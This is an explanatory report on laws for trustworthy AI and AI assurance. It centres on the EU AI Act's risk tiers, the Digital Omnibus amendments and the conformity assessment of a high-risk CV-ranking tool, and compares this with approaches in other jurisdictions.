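# Laws for trustworthy AI: the EU AI Act and other models of AI assurance

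## What trustworthy AI and AI assurance mean in law

Trustworthy AI is the usual term in law and policy for artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. AI assurance is the work of checking whether a system is trustworthy by measuring and evaluating it, or the company that makes it, against stated criteria and communicating the result. Governments apply these ideas very differently. The European Union will require companies to show that certain systems meet legal requirements before they sell them. Colorado will give people notices and human review, and Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits. Chinese authorities review chatbots before the public can use them, while Japan and the United Kingdom rely mostly on existing law and voluntary checks.

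The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of guidance on workplace AI, describes a typical software product that employers buy to rank job applicants. The software compares each candidate's CV and other data with the job description or past hiring data, then produces scores, a list of the top five candidates, or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". A recruiter can overrule it, but the scores are the main input to the decision, and the software could give lower rankings to candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities. The Commission therefore classes it as high-risk, which means EU law allows it only if it meets listed requirements.

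The employer needs to know whether the tool works for its own vacancies and applicants, and how to use it lawfully. It did not build the tool and usually cannot see the data behind it, so it depends on the provider, the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name. EU law calls the employer a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The EU AI Act's rules for deployers, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 26*, require the employer to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The employer must stop using the tool if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk.

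An applicant needs to know that software ranked her, and Article 26 obliges the employer to tell her. After a rejection, she also needs enough detail to decide whether to contest it. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can obtain an explanation of a decision that significantly affects her if she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A suspicious applicant would most like to know whether the tool ranks people like her lower in general, but one person's explanation cannot reveal a pattern across thousands of applications.

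A fault in the tool can recur at every employer that has bought it, so the regulator has to know how the tool performs across groups and customers, who checked it, and whether anyone has reported problems.

None of these EU duties binds the employer yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed key obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the obligations on hiring tools and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

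### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude the employer holds when it relies on the tool's rankings and expects them to be sound. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, or of the company behind it, and does not depend on what anyone thinks. A recruiter can easily trust a biased tool because the sales demonstration went well, or distrust a sound one because of a newspaper story about a different product.

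*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) defines trustworthy AI by adapting the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust between people. On Hawley's account, one person trusts another to do something when she believes he has committed to doing it and relies on him to honour that commitment. Software makes no commitments of its own, so Ferrario looks for them in the system's documentation, which states what the system should achieve in its intended use, such as a level of accuracy or certain safeguards against bias. The system is trustworthy to the degree that it meets those commitments over time.

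If trustworthiness means keeping commitments, outsiders can check it, as a law requires. But a provider could then qualify by promising very little, so someone other than the provider must have a say in what the commitments are. Governments differ on how much of that role they take on themselves.

A law can make AI tools more trustworthy or give people better evidence for telling good ones from bad, but it cannot order an employer to trust one. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses the term "justified trust", which roughly means trust that rests on evidence of trustworthiness. It also argues that firms and consumers will hold back from AI they do not trust. That is a reason to want more trust whether or not it is justified, and government papers on the subject often do not distinguish increasing trust from making sure it is justified.

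### From seven principles to legal duties

The best-known European list of commitments came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission appointed. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. As the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises it, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and it should meet seven requirements:

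1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: those responsible protect personal data, look after the quality of the data and control access to it.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, know its limits, and can get an explanation of its decisions that suits them.
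5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, whatever their disability.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, including future generations, and is sustainable.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the system and its outcomes, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress.

The guidelines were not binding. After a trial that closed in December 2019, the group turned them into a voluntary self-assessment checklist for companies, which it presented in July 2020. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The preamble states that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the 2019 guidelines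 into account (European Commission, *Recital 7*).

To turn a principle into a duty, the law had to specify who owes it and what that person must do. Human oversight became the employer's duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Transparency became, among other things, the duty to tell job applicants about the ranking tool. An inspector can check whether an employer has done either. Checking whether the tool benefits future generations would be much harder, and the principle of well-being has remained mostly an aspiration.

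### The forms of assurance

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy, where an auditor gives investors and lenders grounds for believing a company's accounts. The UK government divides AI assurance into measuring, evaluating and communicating. For the ranking tool, measuring might mean counting how often it shortlists men and women with similar qualifications. Evaluating means comparing that count with a limit taken from a standard or a law. Communicating means giving the finding to the employer, the applicants or the regulator in a form they can use.

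In self-assessment, the provider or deployer checks its own system. This is the easiest form of assurance to arrange, and the assessor knows the system well but also has the most reason to want a favorable result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) classifies internal audits as self-assessment, along with checks by outside contractors who work without robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

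Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and observing the outputs. Anyone with access to the system can do it, including journalists, who have exposed faults in deployed systems without the companies' cooperation. A test result is evidence, and somebody still has to decide whether it is good enough.

Lam and colleagues define an audit as an examination in which an independent outsider checks a system against set criteria and decides whether it passes or fails. They contrast this with an impact assessment, which typically ends in an open list of risks. The auditor can test the system herself or review evidence that the company has gathered. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on review, partly because an auditor who runs her own tests may lack the distance to judge them. This reason has some merit, but all six authors list an affiliation with BABL AI, an auditing firm, and reviewing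 documents is also the more efficient way to run an audit business. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

Certification gives a product or service a public mark. Burges Salmon's *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI* describes it as an outside organisation's confirmation that the product or service reaches a set level of quality or performance. Accreditation applies to the bodies that do the checking. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses whether an organisation can test, inspect or certify competently and impartially.

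Legal terms do not match these definitions neatly. In the EU, a "conformity assessment" is the procedure by which a provider shows before sale that a system meets the legal requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a hiring tool carries out this assessment itself through an internal control procedure, although the term suggests an outside inspection. The procedure does not involve a notified body, the kind of independent organisation that member states designate to assess certain other systems.

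### What any check needs

Whatever its form, a check needs a criterion precise enough for an assessor to reach a clear answer from the evidence. An assessor can check the requirement "the tool must shortlist women at no less than 80% of the rate for men", whether or not 80% is the right threshold, but "the tool must be fair" is too vague to check. The UK government says that without standards "we have advice, not assurance". Technical standards can settle how to measure bias, but someone must also decide how much of it is acceptable, which is as much a political decision as a technical one.

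The assessor then needs access to evidence, which may include the model, its training data and records of how the company manages the model. Companies often withhold this evidence. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government reports that assurance firms named lack of information as a barrier to their work. Their clients may want to protect commercial secrets, put delivery first, or not realise that their systems pose risks. Some may worry about disclosing too much because they do not know what an assessor requires.

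The competence of AI assurance providers is hard to establish because the industry is so young. The roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market but describes the quality of their services as unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues one. Independence depends partly on who pays the auditor. Lam and colleagues accept that the audited company may pay, as it does in finance, if strict safeguards apply. Possible safeguards include banning auditors from selling other services to the same client, making them legally liable for false assurance, and letting the government choose the auditor.

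A bad result must also have consequences. A regulator might block the sale or impose a fine, or the employer might read the report and buy a different tool. The employer can do this only if the report is published, and Lam and colleagues note that most audits of algorithms stay private, often because the client's contract requires it. Outsiders then cannot judge whether the audit was any good, so people who doubted the company come to doubt the auditor, who needs auditing in turn. The accounting scholar Michael Power named this problem the "regress of mistrust".

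### Four choices that divide the laws

Lawmakers must decide when to act. Checking a hiring tool before release can spare applicants harm, but whoever does the check has to predict how the tool will behave at employers that have not bought it yet. A law that applies after harm can rely on evidence of what happened if someone notices it, though an applicant whom the tool ranked two-hundredth seldom learns why.

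Lawmakers must also decide whether to regulate a use, a model or a company. The EU's hiring rules apply to uses. Software that ranks candidates for a recruiter is high-risk, but the Commission leaves out software that ranks vacancies for a job seeker, even though the technique may be much the same. Other rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the base for many products, including hiring tools. California and Illinois regulate companies. Their laws place the main duties on large frontier developers, broadly those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Neither law would cover a small firm with a biased ranking tool.

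Laws differ in who does the checking. It can be the provider itself, an independent auditor or the state, and the people affected can also do part of it. Illinois and California both require large developers to publish their safety practices, but only Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The consequences of failing to meet a legal requirement can range from a ban on sale to official advice. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law, which covers hiring and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The state's earlier law would have required yearly impact assessments, but legislators replaced it before it took effect. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit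 by the AI company x.AI could delay it. The lawsuit was pending when Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) was published.

The table below compares the most characteristic rules of eight jurisdictions as of December 2026. It omits much, including the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models and the ordinary discrimination law that already covers employers in many of these jurisdictions.

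| Jurisdiction | When the law acts | What it regulates | Who checks | Main consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (hiring and other listed uses from December 2027) | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | Use | The provider in most cases; a notified body in some | No lawful sale; fines |
| South Korea | Before and during use | Use, plus the largest models | The company; a ministry can investigate | Order to correct, then fines |
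| Colorado (from January 2027) | Around each decision | Use | People affected; the attorney general | Penalties of up to $20,000 per violation |
| California | Before release and after incidents | Company | The company, in published documents | Civil penalties |
| Illinois (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Before release and after incidents | Company | An independent auditor, every year | Exposure in a published audit report |
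| China | Before public release | Model, as a service to the public | The state | No release |
| Japan | Mostly after harm | No single target | Companies, voluntarily; the government can investigate | Official advice, without fines |
| UK | Mostly after harm | Use, sector by sector | Existing regulators; voluntary assurance | Penalties under existing law |

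## The European case for regulating AI by risk

The EU argues for acting before AI causes harm, in part because harm is hard to prove afterwards. The European Commission's explanatory page *AI Act* uses hiring as an example. People often cannot find out why an AI system produced a result, so a rejected applicant may be unable to show that the system treated her unfairly. Existing law gives her some protection, but the Commission considers it insufficient. The AI Act therefore requires the company that builds such a system to look for faults and reduce them before sale.

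The Commission accepts that most AI systems pose little or no risk, and a law that treated a spam filter like a surgical robot would waste much effort. Duties should therefore rise with risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law as it now stands, gives the legal definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Legislators sorted practices and uses into tiers in advance, so a company can look up its product in a list rather than have its risk calculated individually. The method is predictable but crude, since a list can include a harmless tool or leave out a dangerous one that nobody foresaw.

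Companies also stand to gain from a single set of rules. If each of the 27 member states wrote its own law on hiring software, a provider could face 27 different sets of tests. The Act applies across the EU, and it binds providers based elsewhere if they sell in the EU or if someone uses their system's output there. Rules on hiring tools may still differ between countries, because Article 2 lets member states keep or introduce laws on employers' use of AI that protect workers better.

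### The four tiers

The Commission's 2021 proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risk, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission now presents the law as a pyramid of four risk levels, with minimal or no risk at the bottom.

At the top are the practices that Article 5 bans. Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025:

- manipulation or deception that distorts people's decisions and is likely to cause significant harm;
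- exploitation of a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same result;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life;
- predictions that a person will commit a crime, if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits;
- untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases;
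- inferring emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting individuals by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- live biometric identification by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack.

The Digital Omnibus added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts these as one ban, so it lists nine in total.

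Many ordinary image generators could produce such material if someone tried hard enough, so legislators limited the new bans. A provider breaks the law if it intended the system for this purpose, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and produces the material foreseeably and repeatably without significant technical modification. A user breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) list content filters, training the system to refuse, and abuse detection as possible safeguards. An authority will have to judge whether a provider's safeguards were adequate, and the rules for high-risk systems require much the same kind of judgement.

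An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party assessment of that product. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Annex III lists uses in eight areas. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* names these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and vocational training, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice.

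The Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law, but only within those eight areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of uses already on the list. It must consider, among other things, whether people can realistically opt out and whether they are in a weak position compared with the organisation using the system. These criteria may help explain why hiring is on the list, since an applicant who needs a job can rarely refuse the employer's software.

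Article 6(3) exempts a system in an Annex III area if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
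- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, such as their performance at work. The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. It must record its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show its reasoning to any national authority that asks. Providers have an interest in finding their own products exempt, and the register gives outsiders a chance to notice unjustified exemptions.

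The tier below high-risk covers systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots that must tell people they are machines. The Act sets almost no requirements for the remaining systems beyond a general duty to support AI literacy among staff, though companies can follow voluntary codes. The pyramid is slightly misleading because one system can belong to two levels. A chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants would be high-risk and would also have to disclose that it is a machine. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, with rules that depend on a model's capabilities.

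### Classifying the applicant-ranking tool

Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission published drafts on 19 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI*. Classifying the ranking tool takes five steps.

1. Check that it is an AI system. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* puts this first because not all software counts. An AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The tool does this when it learns from past hiring data how to score a CV. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience probably would not qualify.
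2. Establish its intended purpose. The provider decides what the tool is for, but its instructions, advertising and technical documents all count. It cannot call the tool a filing aid in the manual while its sales brochure promises a list of the five best candidates.
3. Check the bans. Ranking applicants by their CVs is not a banned practice.
4. Look for the tool in the annexes. It is not part of a product in Annex I, but point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI for recruiting or selecting people.
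5. Consider the exemption. The tool evaluates candidates, and recruiters rely mainly on its scores, so its influence on the decision is material. It also appears to profile applicants, which would rule out the exemption by itself.

The tool is therefore high-risk, and the recruiter's power to overrule it does not change that. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that human involvement matters only as evidence that a system's task is narrow or preparatory, or that it merely improves finished work. If human review alone exempted a tool, an employer could escape the rules by having someone sign off every list.

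Small changes to the tool can alter the result. Every row of this table except the last comes from the European Commission's draft examples. The last row is an inference from Article 5 and assumes that a job interview counts as part of the workplace.

| Change to the tool | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It only organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Limited task with no material effect on selection |
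| It only checks professional licences against an official register | Exempt | Gives a factual answer: confirmed or not confirmed |
| It only schedules interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| It only looks for bias in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt | Reviews completed decisions |
| Applicants use it to rank vacancies for themselves | Outside Annex III | The employer does not control it |
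| It chooses which social media users see a job advertisement | High-risk | Affects who learns of the vacancy |
| It assigns shifts to staff according to punctuality and ratings | High-risk | Evaluates workers and allocates their tasks |
| It infers applicants' emotions from video interviews | Probably banned | Article 5 bans emotion inference in the workplace |

The exempt CV database differs only slightly from a high-risk tool. In another of the Commission's examples, a recruitment agency uses software to search its CV databases for people who meet set criteria and produce a shortlist. The Commission classes this software as high-risk, so a provider could lose its exemption by improving its database's search function. The draft is also inconsistent, because it describes organising CVs as a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks.

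An employer can also become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 if it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, because this changes the chatbot's intended purpose. The chatbot's maker must normally supply documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored such a warning would have to test and document a system it did not build, without a right to the maker's help.

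### What a high-risk system must meet

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements, and the provider is responsible for meeting them.

- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse, and reduces them throughout the system's life. Before sale it tests the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
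- Article 10, data: training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias. If a tool learns from past hiring, the provider has to ask whom those employers tended to reject.
- Article 11, technical documentation: the provider prepares a file before sale that allows an authority to assess the system, and keeps it up to date.
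- Article 12, record-keeping: the system automatically logs events, so that people can trace how it operated and spot risks.
- Article 13, information for deployers: the instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups.
- Article 14, human oversight: the design must allow a person to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. It must also help her stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.
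- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must perform consistently and resist attacks. For a ranking tool, these could include a CV with hidden text that tricks the software into giving a high score.

The provider must also run a quality management system, keep its documentation for ten years, and correct, disable or withdraw an AI system that does not comply.

Hardly any of these requirements contain a number. Accuracy must be "appropriate" and the remaining risk "acceptable", and the provider is the first to judge both. A law that covers both surgical robots and CV-screening software needs some flexibility, but the Act does not specify how large a gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates a provider may tolerate. The technical standards meant to supply much of the missing detail are late.

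### Deployers' duties and fines

An employer that uses the ranking tool must follow the instructions, keep logs and tell applicants about it. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. Before using any high-risk system at the workplace, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Once the tool is in use, the employer must monitor it and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination by the tool could count as one.

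Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm those people might suffer. They must also explain how staff will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale.

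A city council that buys the ranking tool must do all this, but a supermarket chain that uses it to reject ten times as many applicants does not have to. This fits poorly with the principle that duties should rise with risk, because the rule depends on the employer's legal status even though the applicants face the same software.

Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). For breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3% (Glacis, *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*). The limit for large companies is the higher of the two figures, so a provider with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for breaking the high-risk rules. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. The Omnibus extended this relief to small mid-caps, which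 are companies that have outgrown the official medium-sized category, but not for banned practices. Member states write the detailed penalty rules and can also provide for warnings.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and both signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's recitals give practical reasons for delaying the high-risk rules: standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and compliance had turned out to be a heavier burden than expected. The size of that burden is still disputed.

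| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, except for rules with their own dates |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |
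| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III by 16 months and those for Annex I by a year. Many applicants may have to wait longer, because under Article 111 a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of it. If a provider releases its ranking tool in November 2027 and then leaves the design alone, neither the provider nor a private employer that uses the tool would owe the high-risk duties for that version, including the duty to tell applicants about the tool. Most software changes often, so few products may stay exempt for long, but providers have a reason to keep an old design.

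Another change makes it easier to check AI systems for bias. Testing whether a tool ranks disabled applicants lower requires knowing which applicants are disabled, but EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use it to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, so an employer can test the ranking tool on its own applicants.

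Article 4a sets strict conditions for using sensitive data to correct bias. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose, and whoever uses the sensitive data must secure them and delete them once the bias is corrected. No other party may have access. Read literally, that condition could keep the data from an independent auditor, who may need them most. Article 4a also does not require deployers to look for bias.

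The AI literacy duty is now weaker. Companies originally had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Probably only a company that does nothing would breach this duty. The people who oversee a high-risk system must still be competent and trained. Providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption must still register their systems but can supply fewer details.

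Manufacturers faced overlapping requirements from the AI Act and older product laws. The Omnibus takes machinery out of most of the Act, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit individual AI Act requirements where product law already protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of "safety component" to exclude components that serve only convenience or performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

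The AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with AI, gains a larger role in enforcement. It alone supervises providers that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also supervises providers of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect business premises, order companies to give it access to their systems and impose fines. A company that refuses to comply can face further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

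Who supervises a ranking tool will therefore depend on who made the model inside it. If a start-up builds the tool on another company's model, a national authority supervises the start-up. If the model's developer sells its own tool, the AI Office supervises the developer, while national authorities still supervise employers outside the developer's corporate group. A national authority that finds signs of a fault in the tool at one of those employers can ask the AI Office to act against the developer. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will.

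## How conformity assessment works under the EU AI Act

The EU took its method for checking high-risk AI from its laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, legislators have limited such laws to "essential requirements", according to the European Ombudsman. A law might require that a toy not choke a child, and leave engineers in standards organisations to work out how large its parts must be. The manufacturer checks the product, or has an independent body check it if the law requires that, and then puts the CE mark on it to declare that it meets EU law. Most products with the mark have never been inspected by an official, although people often take it for a seal of official approval.

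A 2008 decision turned this practice into a set of eight procedures, labelled A to H, from which legislators choose when they write a product law. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body trace how the AI Act fits into this set. They report that even before it drafted the Act, the Commission wanted to avoid having the same product checked twice. If a surgical robot already goes through a procedure for medical devices, its AI can be checked in that same procedure.

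A ranking tool is not part of any such product, so the AI Act has to set out the procedure itself. It provides two procedures: internal control under Annex VI, which applies to hiring tools, and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII.

### The ranking tool, step by step

The provider begins with the risk management file. Suppose the developers notice that the tool marks down candidates with gaps in their careers, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage. The file should record this risk, what the developers did about it, how they tested the remedy and how much risk remains. The provider also records in the file how much risk it considers acceptable.

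The quality management system concerns the company more than the tool. Article 17 requires written procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reporting, among other things, and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for each. For example, a company might set out who can release a new version and which tests it must pass first. A small firm's system can be simpler than a large one's. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, lets small and medium-sized companies simplify parts of the system if they have no partner or linked enterprises. Previously, only microenterprises could do so.

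The provider then completes the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV lists. It must cover what the tool is for, what its developers designed it to optimise, where the training data came from and how people labelled them. It must also include signed and dated test reports, the tool's accuracy for the groups of people on whom employers will use it, and a list of the technical standards the provider applied. If the provider applied none, the documentation must describe how the provider met the requirements. Smaller companies can use a shorter form, which the Commission has to produce.

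With the file complete, the provider can carry out the conformity assessment. *Annex VI* prescribes three checks:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

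Examining the documentation is the most important step, since a company can follow its own plans faithfully and still build a biased tool. Annex VI lets the provider decide how to conduct this examination. It sets no minimum number of tests and no qualifications for the assessor, who may be the person who wrote the documentation.

If the provider is satisfied that its tool complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity. Under the Act, drawing up this declaration makes the provider responsible for the tool's compliance (Council of the EU, 2024), so it cannot easily blame a supplier if the declaration is false. The provider then adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software if people can easily reach it from the tool's interface.

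Before selling the tool, the provider also registers itself and the tool in an EU database. For hiring tools, the entry is public and includes the intended purpose, a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use. The instructions may be the most useful document for a rejected applicant because they include the tool's accuracy, but she would need to know the product's name to find them.

After the sale, the provider collects and analyses data on how the tool performs at the employers that use it. It must follow a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools start, to publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan.

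| Step | Evidence | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Record of risks, remedies and test results | The provider; authorities on request |
| Quality management | Written procedures and responsibilities | The provider; authorities on request |
| Technical documentation | The Annex IV file, with signed test reports | The provider; authorities on request |
| Internal control | No separate report prescribed | The provider |
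| Declaration of conformity | Signed statement | Authorities; the public through the database |
| CE mark | Mark in or near the interface | The employer and its recruiters |
| Registration | Database entry with instructions for use | The public |
| Monitoring | Plan, performance data, incident reports | The provider; authorities receive incident reports |

The employer gets the instructions and the CE mark but has no general right to see the test reports. A national equality body can obtain the file if it needs it for its work. Under the Omnibus, the equality body asks the market surveillance authority, which must request the documents from the provider if the authority does not have them. An equality body will probably ask only once it suspects a problem, so on the ordinary route nobody outside the provider has to read the file before the tool starts ranking people.

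Jacobs and colleagues point out another weakness of internal control. The provider assesses its quality management system once, and Annex VI has no equivalent of the periodic audits that a notified body conducts. The provider must still maintain the system, and an authority can inspect it at any time.

This arrangement could change without a new law. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, notes that the Commission can extend third-party assessment to other high-risk systems whose providers have not applied harmonised standards or common specifications. A ranking tool might therefore need an outside assessor one day. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing or inadequate.

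### When a notified body examines the system

Biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Annex III list that may need a notified body. They include systems that identify people at a distance, categorise them by their physical features or infer their emotions. The provider can choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. Most of those standards do not exist yet, so a company that wanted to sell shops a system for reading customers' emotions would have to go to a notified body. For biometric systems that the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority acts as the notified body.

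The provider picks the notified body and submits two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the technical documentation of the product. It must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. The European Commission's *Annex VII* then gives the assessors considerable powers:

- They can have full access to the training, validation and test data where their work requires it, including by remote connection.
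- They can demand more evidence or further tests and, if the provider's tests do not satisfy them, must run adequate ones themselves.
- They can examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have failed.
- They can enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems.

An assessor at a notified body who doubts a face recognition system's error rates for older women can ask for the test images, order a new test or run one. If the system fails to meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Without a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully add the CE mark or sell the system.

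A certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years. During that time, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system and can test the product again. The provider must also tell the body about changes that could affect compliance. The audits are a large part of what the Annex VII procedure adds, because they let an assessor check whether staff follow the procedures described in the application.

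Notified bodies are often private firms, and the provider pays them. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised this contractual relationship. The Omnibus keeps it even for systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission becomes responsible for the third-party assessment of those systems, but it must entrust the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. The main protection is that a national authority must be satisfied that an applicant is independent and competent before designating it as a notified body. Applicants usually show this through accreditation.

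The Omnibus added a list of codes that define what each body may assess. A body that wanted to assess remote face identification systems would apply for AIB 0201 (remote biometric identification) and a technology code such as AIH 0204 (machine learning on images and video). Another code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. The codes are meant to stop bodies from certifying systems outside their expertise, such as a camera system when a body only knows how to assess systems that use tables of patient data.

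No reliable count of the bodies designated under the AI Act by December 2026 is readily available. The Omnibus gives slow progress on national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for delaying the high-risk rules, which suggests that capacity was short in the summer of 2026. A shortage would matter most for biometric systems, because existing notified bodies can assess AI inside regulated products for a while without a new designation.

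### AI inside regulated products

When AI is part of a product such as a medical device or a lift, the provider follows the procedure in that product's own law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. This avoids a second procedure, but many of the older procedures suit hardware better than software. In some, the assessor examines the product closely but does not audit the company. That may be enough for a pressure vessel, but an AI system may behave unpredictably or change with use. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection of such a system proves little unless the assessor also examines how the company monitors it and responds to faults.

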